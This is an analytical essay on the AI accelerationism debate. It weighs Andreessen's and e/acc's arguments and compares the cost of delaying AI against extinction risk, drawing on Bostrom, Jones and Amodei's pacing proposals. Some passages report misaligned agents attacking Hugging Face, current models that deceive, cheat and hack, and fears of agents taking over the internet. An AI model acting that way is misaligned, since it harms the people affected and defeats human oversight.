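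Andreessen also worries that governments will use AI rules to control speech. After watching years of argument about what social media companies should remove, he concluded that any system for banning terrible content will grow until it covers unpopular opinions. If people come to depend on AI for most of what they read and do, whoever controls its answers will have enormous influence. This is a good reason to be careful about laws on what a chatbot may say, but a much weaker reason to oppose laws that make companies monitor their AI agents or protect their models from theft.

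The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to draft rules carefully, and perhaps to reject some of them, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Andreessen himself says that bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

### Who pays for the argument

Andreessen also attacks the motives of people who warn about AI risk. He says that anyone paid a salary or grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger, that researchers who build AI exaggerate its dangers to make their work seem important, and that concern about AI risk has become an apocalyptic cult. Jacobs replies that Andreessen never examines his own motives, although he will grow much richer if AI succeeds.

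In October 2026 Alexander gave evidence against three versions of the charge that AI companies warn of extinction out of self-interest. The first is that the warnings make their products sound capable enough to run an office. The second is that they distract people from harms such as plagiarism. The third, and most popular, is that the companies want regulatory capture. Alexander replies to all three that researchers outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, as Grace's surveys suggest. Some insiders also gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of shares when he left OpenAI, because he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

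Alexander adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei discussed the danger that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a debate with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories under an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

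This is convincing evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude, but weaker evidence about his company's present interests. In 2026 he called for companies to "pace" the development of the most powerful models. A rule that slowed everyone would also preserve the leaders' lead, so it could profit Anthropic even if Amodei proposed it for honest reasons. Financial interest does not reliably predict opinions in this debate, though. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, according to Alexander, and says he isn't worried.

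The insiders who warn of doom could be sincere but wrong. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that they mean what they say. But he thinks nearly all of them belong to the Rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, and that outsiders needn't share its beliefs. Shared membership may explain why people in a few laboratories agree so closely, but it explains the results of Grace's surveys less well, because those surveys reached far beyond the laboratories.

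The opponents of safety rules have money behind them too. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) examines the reaction to Coxon's resignation in September 2026, sorting more than 10,000 Twitter posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members put AI risk first. Other posts tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. The number of posts in every category rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

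Much of this came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, political groups or the White House. They included a16z and Leading The Future, an industry group that runs a super PAC (an American political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections). Leading The Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including a16z and Brockman. Johnston also names Innovation Council Action and Alliance For The Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. The White House shared a Pentagon post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

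Johnston's study identifies the most vocal critics of AI safety but can't show that they were coordinating, because critics would have posted more after Coxon's resignation even if no one had organised them. He also found the accounts by searching for people who were making these attacks, so he cannot say how many sceptics overall have ties to industry. He concedes that several busy accounts had no known ties, and that well-funded groups are promoting the other side.

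Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with the view that AI safety is a corporate plot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing in September 2026, but Brockman, its president, had helped to fund a campaign against regulation. Companies and the people who run them have conflicting interests, and rejecting every argument with money behind it would leave few on either side.

### The precautionary principle

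The precautionary principle is the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they are certain of it. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, contains a mild version. It says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A strict version bans an activity until its promoters prove it safe.

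Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He is right about the strict version he has in mind, since nobody could have proved fire safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strict version also contradicts itself. Nuclear reactors might kill people, but so might smoke from the coal that replaces them, so a strict rule forbids both. Sunstein does defend a narrower principle for catastrophic or irreversible harms.

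Andreessen claims that activists invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power, a move he calls perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He says Project Independence, which President Nixon launched in 1973, called for 1,000 American reactors by 2000. But the principle took shape in West German environmental law in the 1970s, and officials there applied it to air pollution. American utilities were cancelling reactors by the middle of that decade, before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, because construction costs had risen and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. Safety rules accounted for some of those costs, but people still dispute how much.

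His main point still holds after these corrections. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution. Countries that built coal plants because they feared reactors therefore had many deaths they could have avoided. Hardly anyone noticed these deaths because they happened one at a time, while a reactor accident is in the news for weeks.

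How far this carries over to AI depends on whether people could recover from a mistake. Suppose a country expects coal to kill 10,000 people a year, and expects reactors to have one accident every thirty years that kills 9,000. The reactors would kill 300 people a year on average, so they are a much better choice. If accidents turn out to be three times as common, the reactors would still kill only 900 people a year, and the country could learn from each accident and redesign the reactors or close them. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to learn from the mistake and correct it.

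People also knew far more about nuclear reactors than they do about superintelligence. Engineers understood fission well, and physicists could calculate the limits of even the worst accidents. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and few techno-optimists want governments to stop restricting them. Andreessen replies, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that AI is "math and code" and can't be locked away like plutonium. That is a reason to doubt that controls would work, but it doesn't settle whether effective controls would be desirable.

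He could also reply that deaths from coal smoke are irreversible for the people who die. That is true, which is why the harm from delay matters even to someone who fears extinction. But a society that loses people to coal can still decide later to build reactors.

Andreessen applies precautionary reasoning to governments. He says that stopping the spread of AI would require a world government that watched every computer, so oppressive that "we would not have a society left to protect". He gives no probability for this outcome and treats its scale as reason enough to resist. His worry is reasonable, because permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe. But if he takes one unproven and irreversible disaster this seriously, he can't reject concern about another merely because nobody has proved it will happen. Many safety proposals, such as incident reports and tests before release,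 are also far less intrusive than watching every computer.

### What Andreessen concedes, and his argument about China

Andreessen fully accepts one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI to defend against cyberattacks and biological weapons, an idea Buterin has since developed in reply to him. Jacobs asks who would build these defences, since Andreessen wants governments to stay out of the way. Andreessen opposes restrictions on developers, but he does want governments to work with companies on defence.

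He thinks the greatest risk is that China wins the race, because its government would use AI to control populations at home and abroad. Even if he is right about China's aims, safety rules need not reduce America's lead by much. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's argument that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. On a fixed budget, a 2% rise in costs would reduce that advantage from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Alexander thinks controls on chip exports matter far more. His figures cover modest rules of the kind legislators have proposed, not an American pause lasting years.

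Andreessen's plan also conflicts with his aim. He wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, but Chinese companies and the Chinese state could download open-source models as easily as anyone else.

By 2026 Andreessen expected slower change than the manifesto's talk of an intelligence "takeoff" might suggest. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) reports his view that both utopians and doomers overestimate the pace, because AI has to work its way through a messy world of 8 billion people. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blames regulation, policy choices and infrastructure for the delay more than technology. His view on timing is therefore close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. On his account, fear of extinction can also explain only part of the delay he deplores, since building codes and hospital procedures would slow AI even if nobody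 worried about superintelligence.

### The founders of effective accelerationism

Andreessen's manifesto lists two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. The people behind them helped found effective accelerationism. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing and later co-founded Extropic, a company that makes computing hardware for AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that his announcement of the movement in May 2022 drew praise, criticism and bafflement.

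It began partly as a joke. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, Verdon says that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". The name e/acc imitates EA, the usual abbreviation for effective altruism. But the founders also had a serious theory. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, build it up from physics:

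1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into waste heat. Physicists call this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is one result, because organisms that capture energy can copy themselves. Intelligence is another, because it helps organisms find resources.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism moves resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
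4. Governments cannot steer this process well, because any model that officials can understand is too simple for a chaotic system.
5. People should therefore speed the process up, and so follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

### What the physics can predict

The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England. He started from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Crooks compared the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

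P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy, or disorder, that the process adds to its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. When a billiard ball slows on the cloth, its energy becomes heat. If it loses one joule at room temperature, ΔS/k is about 2.4 × 10²⁰, so nobody will ever see the cloth cool and set the ball moving again.

England extended this to compare two states that a system might end up in when an outside source, such as the Sun, keeps supplying it with energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a reader's critique of England's paper, explains that four factors determine which state is more likely.

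| Factor | The more likely end state is the one that |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | is closer to thermal equilibrium with its surroundings |
| Reversibility | can more easily turn back into the starting state |
| Average dissipation | turns more work into heat as it forms |
| Consistency | dissipates a similar amount by whichever path it forms |

The four factors add up to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. E/acc relies on the third factor, dissipation, but the others can outweigh it. If dissipation contributed +5 in favour of life and the difficulty of assembling living things contributed −8, the total would be −3, making life about twenty times less likely than its absence.

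The critique finds no mistake in England's derivation but argues that it predicts very little. If a tree and its soil were inside a barrier that only radiation could cross, sunlight striking the leaves would eventually become heat. If the tree died, the same sunlight would heat the soil directly, so the tree gains nothing from the third factor. The same is largely true of the Earth, which would turn sunlight into heat with or without life. Mercury is lifeless, yet it receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but much closer to the Sun.

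Forests absorb more light than bare sand, so life sometimes affects dissipation. But a scientist would still have to study a planet's chemistry in detail to find out whether it will produce life, or a society's institutions to find out whether it will become more intelligent. England's theory also applies to systems that receive energy from outside. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole does not, so the theory doesn't support the claim that the universe has a "will".

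Jezos and bayeslord also draw on biology for the argument about markets. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, according to which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of all investment is in companies that grow 10% a year and half is in companies that don't grow. Average growth starts at 5% and rises to 5.24% after a year, because the growing companies now make up a larger share. If the two groups had grown at 4% and 6%, the average would have reached only 5.01%. By this argument, a regulator who makes every company behave alike slows the rise in average growth.

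This is a sensible argument for letting people experiment, but "fitness" here means only growth, so a fraud that grows 10% a year counts as much as a hospital that grows at the same rate. Selection also requires survivors, so variety helps a society learn when each failure stays local. If a hundred companies each try something with a 1% chance of destroying everyone, humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving all hundred attempts.

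### From what happens to what should happen

Even if thermodynamics did favour growing civilisations, it would not follow that people should help them grow. The first three steps of the founders' argument describe what happens, but the fifth is about what people should do, so it needs the further premise that people ought to promote whatever physics favours. A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* tested that premise with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger organisms. Nobody would accept this, even if the doctor described the nitrogen cycle accurately. Infant mortality was also natural for most of history, and people were right to fight it.

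A defender could say that the goal is intelligence and consciousness, and that physics only shows how they spread. This is a better position, but its conclusion rests on the value of conscious life rather than on thermodynamics. It also gives its defenders a reason to care about catastrophe. An AI that killed everyone and covered the planets with factories would capture far more free energy than humanity does, so it would be an improvement by the thermodynamic standard. Anyone who values consciousness would have to ask whether that AI was conscious.

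Jezos and bayeslord consider this, but say there is no need to worry about intelligent "zombies" without consciousness, because conscious systems would out-compete them. They give no evidence, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. This guess matters a great deal because some of the founders, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They think intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars, and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Someone who holds this view may not regard the replacement of humans by AI as a catastrophe.

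Andreessen gives no sign of agreeing. His manifesto says that machines work for us and that people will always be the masters of technology. He also says that AI can never come alive, whereas the founders of e/acc expect consciousness to emerge once intelligence is large and complex enough. These accounts of AI can't both be true, though Andreessen and the e/acc founders both conclude that we should build it quickly.

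### If progress cannot be stopped

E/acc also presents the process as inevitable. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technology and capital "cannot be stopped". If so, it is hard to see why anyone should join a movement to help it along, or fear the people who want to slow it down.

The claim makes more sense if the outcome is inevitable but people can change the speed. Even then, thermodynamics gives no reason to prefer a higher speed, because it concerns which way a reaction tends to go, not how quickly. Petrol can burn steadily in an engine or explode in a tank, with much the same final products. An accelerationist who accepts that people can choose the speed has to defend a higher one by its effects on people, as Andreessen does when he talks about lives lost to delay.

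The example of nuclear power also counts against the claim that technological progress is inevitable. If fear and regulation held back reactors for half a century, as Andreessen believes, then societies can stop a profitable technology for a long time. Accelerationists who use that history as a warning can't also say that restraint is futile.

### Verdon and centralised power

In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Hsu interviewed Verdon for the documentary *Machine God*. They spent more than twenty minutes on the physics and also discussed Verdon's other main objection to AI safety, that the doomers' measures centralise power.

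According to the 2022 notes, when a few people at the top control a system, everyone suffers if those people are corrupt, and information becomes less accurate on its way up to them. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) took up the idea of spreading control through a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment to the American constitution protects the right to bear arms, and a similar right to AI would stop governments and large companies from keeping the most powerful systems to themselves.

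The worry that safety policy could concentrate power does not depend on accelerationists' claims about thermodynamics, and many people who fear superintelligence share it. A government that licensed only three companies to build advanced AI would give them, and itself, great power over everyone else. If the government could never lose that power, safety policy would have caused an existential catastrophe. Whether it is wise to give everyone powerful AI instead depends on how easily people can defend themselves against those who misuse it.

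But wanting AI to spread is different from wanting it to improve quickly, and the two aims can conflict. Training a leading model takes data centres that only a handful of companies can afford. If those companies build as fast as possible, their lead may grow. A pause could also protect their lead by keeping out newcomers. Someone whose main fear is concentrated power should therefore care more about who owns AI than about how fast it advances. Even broad ownership would not be enough if the owners could not control their systems, because power could then pass to the systems themselves.

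## The cost of delaying AI

Accelerationists' strongest argument against caution is that delaying AI kills people. Andreessen calls slowing AI "a form of murder" because AI could prevent deaths, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. This argument does not depend on thermodynamics or on anyone's motives, and people who fear extinction can accept its premise that AI could save lives. About 60 million people die each year, and an AI that could cure the main diseases would save many of them.

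### What Andreessen has to assume

Andreessen has to assume that AI can prevent deaths that medicine would not prevent without it. Many people who worry about AI agree. Amodei, who now wants to slow AI down, thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The argument against delay also depends on the slowdown affecting the AI that would save lives. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Most safety proposals concern the largest general-purpose models, and a rule delaying them would not take Waymo's cars off the road. But scientists increasingly use general-purpose models in research, so limiting these models would probably delay some cures.

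Delaying AI by a year could delay cures by a year. If AI designs a drug in a week and trials take eight years, starting a year later means patients get the drug a year later. But if researchers already have more promising drugs than they can test, a better model will mostly add to the drugs waiting for trials, so delaying AI would delay cures by less.

Finally, the argument assumes that AI that arrives sooner won't kill more people than it saves. Andreessen says "any" deceleration leads to more deaths, which can't be right if some delays prevent a disaster. Fortune also made this objection, asking about the lives AI could end.

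"Murder" is the wrong word even if all these assumptions hold. A regulator who holds back a drug to test it may cause deaths but does not intend them. If failing to prevent a death were murder, anyone who spent $10,000 on software instead of malaria nets would have murdered two or three people. By the same standard, a company that rushed out a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be responsible for 82 million expected deaths. The serious version of Andreessen's claim is a comparison between the deaths a delay causes and the deaths it prevents.

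### A break-even sum

Suppose advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. Each year 60 million people die, so that many would die during a one-year delay. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 60 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

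No AI will prevent all deaths from the day it arrives. If it prevented a tenth of them, a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths, and the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,400.

Most people who die in a given year are old, so counting years of life also lowers the threshold. If AI could save all 60 million and give each of them another ten years on average, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, or 328 billion years in total, so the threshold would be 0.18 percentage points. But if AI also ended ageing, everyone would have centuries left to live, and the threshold would return to about 0.7 percentage points.

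The table shows how much of the risk a year of extra safety work would have to remove.

| Chance of extinction without the delay | AI prevents all deaths | The same, counted in years of life | AI prevents a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | More than all of it | 48% | 19% |
| 5% | 15% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure and expects AI to end death should not want to wait a year, because the whole risk is smaller than the threshold. If the risk is 10%, a year's delay is worth it if safety researchers can remove a fourteenth of that risk in the time. Nobody has measured how quickly they reduce it, so this calculation can't settle the dispute, but Andreessen's conclusion requires either a low risk or very slow progress on safety. Disasters that people would survive, such as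 a permanent takeover by AI, are further reasons to wait that the calculation leaves out.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the delay argument in much more detail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will die anyway if nobody does. He compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die soon without it. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which people who fear superintelligence often use.

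His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that superintelligence could improve medicine enough to keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which implies an average remaining life of about 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is *x*, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

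But few people propose to wait forever, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. He assumes that the risk falls by a constant fraction each year. The best waiting time, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the initial risk and r measures how fast it falls. The yearly chance of death is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative answer, launching at once is best. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months.

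| Yearly fall in the risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

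A long delay makes sense only when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it at a moderate speed. If the research achieves nothing, people die waiting for no benefit, and if it works very fast, a short delay is enough.

Bostrom then relaxes his assumptions one at a time. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because most of the 1,400 years are distant. So should people who value their first extra decade more than their hundredth. People should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He also thinks a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should hurry, because sick and old people have the least to lose and may not live to see a later launch.

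### A short pause at the end

Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI, then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then to slow as they solve the easier problems. In one of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% a year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause before deployment is 1.3 years.

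Bostrom's model favours launching the system after that 1.3-year pause, even though it would still have about a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the model, everyone now alive will otherwise die within about a century, so they have little to lose compared with the 1,400 years they might gain. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched such a system would be imposing the risk on 8 billion people, including children with 70 years ahead of them and people who would never have consented.

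The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gets his yearly chance of death by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left, but that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people have a very low chance of dying this year and a high one decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than he assumes. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly ten years, even allowing for the rising death rate of people now alive as they age. The correction makes less difference if safety research is very fast.

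Better medicine would further reduce the harm from delay. Bostrom notes that if people expected treatments for ageing to arrive without superintelligence, most of them could accept a wait of decades for a safer system. This is a reason to speed up medical AI even while slowing the most powerful general systems. Andreessen's argument does not distinguish between the two.

Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised Bostrom's paper as saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, also read it as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, older people have more reason than most to want an early launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

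Bostrom himself is more cautious and says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that he has left out other important factors, the largest of which is the effect on people not yet born.

### When future people count

Bostrom (2003) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion 23 years earlier. *Astronomical Waste* begins with what looks like an extreme argument for speed. If humanity could one day settle the stars around our galaxy, every second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives, even if each star supports only 10 billion people.

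But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of flourishing. Bostrom concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should concentrate on safety, even if that means a very long delay.

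The two papers are compatible because their calculations include different people. In 2003 Bostrom had already written that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, since those people must live long enough to benefit. On that view, a year's delay must lower the risk by up to 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a billion years of future lives count fully, the required reduction is only about one in a billion.

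Most people are somewhere between these views. They care about their grandchildren and perhaps about whether humanity survives, but they care less about a person who might live in a million years than about their neighbour. Giving future people even a small weight favours waiting, because there could be so many of them. Thorstad's argument that humanity may not survive for long anyway weakens this reason for waiting but does not remove it.

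Accelerationists who appeal to future generations therefore weaken their own argument against delay. Andreessen wants the human population to grow beyond 50 billion and settle other planets. If those future people count, his argument that people will die if AI is delayed becomes much weaker, because a delay would only postpone their lives, while extinction would prevent them.

### Riches and longer lives

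Accelerationists also expect AI to make people rich. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024), an economist who later modelled spending on AI safety, asked how much risk of extinction that would justify. Houlden (2024), in a summary for non-economists, describes the choice in Jones's model as how long to run AI before shutting it down.

In Jones's main example, AI makes income grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. At first, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. People should stop using AI when it becomes worth ten times as much as they consume, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction then equals the gain from 10% more consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them, which economists call risk aversion.

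| Risk aversion | Value of each further doubling of income | Years of AI | Income multiplies by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the last doubling | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | Half the last doubling | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter of the last doubling | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Someone in the top row would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction to become 55 times richer. Someone in the second row would shut AI down after less than five years. Economists often assume a risk aversion of 2 or more, at which even unlimited wealth would not justify much risk. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being on Jones's scale is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so the most they should risk for unlimited wealth is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. With a risk aversion of 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the acceptable risk falls to 8%. It is lower still if incomes would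 have grown without AI, according to notes on a lecture by Jones (Markus Academy, 2025).

Longer lives change the result because extra years lose value more slowly than extra money does. Jones told SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy, that if AI halved death rates, the risk people should accept would rise from 4% to 25% or more. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and value each future year 1% less than the one before. The rest of a life is then worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the chance of death raises this to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so a person breaks even at a 25% risk.

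The example's growth rate and yearly risk are assumptions, but the contrast between higher incomes and longer lives holds for many other values. Andreessen puts growth first, but in Jones's model growth is a poor reason to risk extinction, and only the hope of much longer lives could justify a large risk. An accelerationist therefore needs evidence that AI will cut death rates soon, and that safer AI developed more slowly would not do the same a few years later.

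### Amodei's plan to slow down

By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were discussing delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also thought that more capable agents, if they were as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

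He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the alignment of the models available then was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said none of this meant halting technical progress.

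If advanced AI would otherwise end all deaths, a two-year delay would lead to 120 million deaths and would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to be justified. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks two years of work would halve it should readily accept the delay, but someone who puts it at 1% should not, unless they expect AI to save fewer lives or they count future generations.

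Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race was dangerous but objected to letting the companies police themselves. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection is about who should set the pace, and it supports putting the limits into law.

Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summed up an accelerationist's reason for caution as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A serious accident could lead governments to ban AI for far longer than any planned delay. Suppose an accident would bring a 20-year ban, and a year of extra safety work lowers the chance of an accident from 15% to 5%. That year of work saves two years of expected delay, so even someone who cares only about speed should accept it.

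### Waiting periods and the AI Futures Project's reply

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws in November that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators, and would set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, along with wider limits on pace. Under the speed limit, a company that built a much more capable model could not use it to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believed companies could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted this optimism without arguing for it.

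The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied a day after the essay appeared. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supported the waiting period but called for a longer one. In the group's model, applying the rule to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, which would delay the second milestone by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

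The table shows the break-even calculation for these delays, assuming that everything AI does for health would arrive later by the same amount. The ten-year slowdown in the last row is an illustration.

| Proposal | Delay | Fall in risk needed if AI ends all deaths | If AI prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |
| 60–90 day wait | 3.5–5 months | 0.2–0.3 points | 0.02–0.03 points |
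| Amodei's extra year or two | 1–2 years | 0.7–1.5 points | 0.07–0.15 points |
| Long slowdown | 10 years | 7 points | 0.7 points |

The waiting periods would do little harm compared with the risk. Even on the assumption most favourable to Andreessen, anyone who thinks the risk is 5% should accept the 60–90 day rule if it removes about a sixteenth of that risk. Whether it would do so depends on what researchers can learn about a model in a few months.

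Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If a slowdown of a year or two is enough, America's lead over China might allow it, but a ten-year slowdown requires an agreement with China.

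A ten-year slowdown is also much harder to justify if we count only people now alive. It makes sense if the risk is 20% and ten years would remove most of it, but not if the risk is 5% and AI would end all deaths. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the slowdown could be acceptable even at a 5% risk.

### Sanders and a permanent ban

Senator Sanders's bill would go much further. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reported that he wanted the pause to start immediately and the ban on superintelligence to be permanent, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents.

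Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to make sure that the systems about to speed up AI research were well monitored and aligned. One of his worries is that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a global halt. When the pause ended, companies could immediately train much larger models, and people would have had no chance to get used to the steps in between.

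Patel and Bostrom both want to hold off on pausing until a pause would help most, but perhaps no one will recognise that moment. Amodei says there is almost no end to what researchers can learn from current models, which suggests they don't need to wait for better ones to study. If AI research speeds up as much as he fears, the best time to pause could last only a few weeks.

The delay argument is strongest against a permanent ban, because people would never get the benefits that only superintelligence could provide. On Bostrom's main assumptions, someone who cared only about the lifespans of people now alive would favour such a ban only if they put the risk above 97%. That threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to each life. But if ordinary medical AI could provide most of those extra years, people now alive would lose far less from a ban on superintelligence.

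### Whether a pause would end

A temporary pause might also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, compares AI with human cloning and editing genes that children inherit. It is unclear whether governments will ever lift their bans on either. The post leaves open whether a brief pause would be good, but argues that there is a considerable chance any pause would become an indefinite ban.

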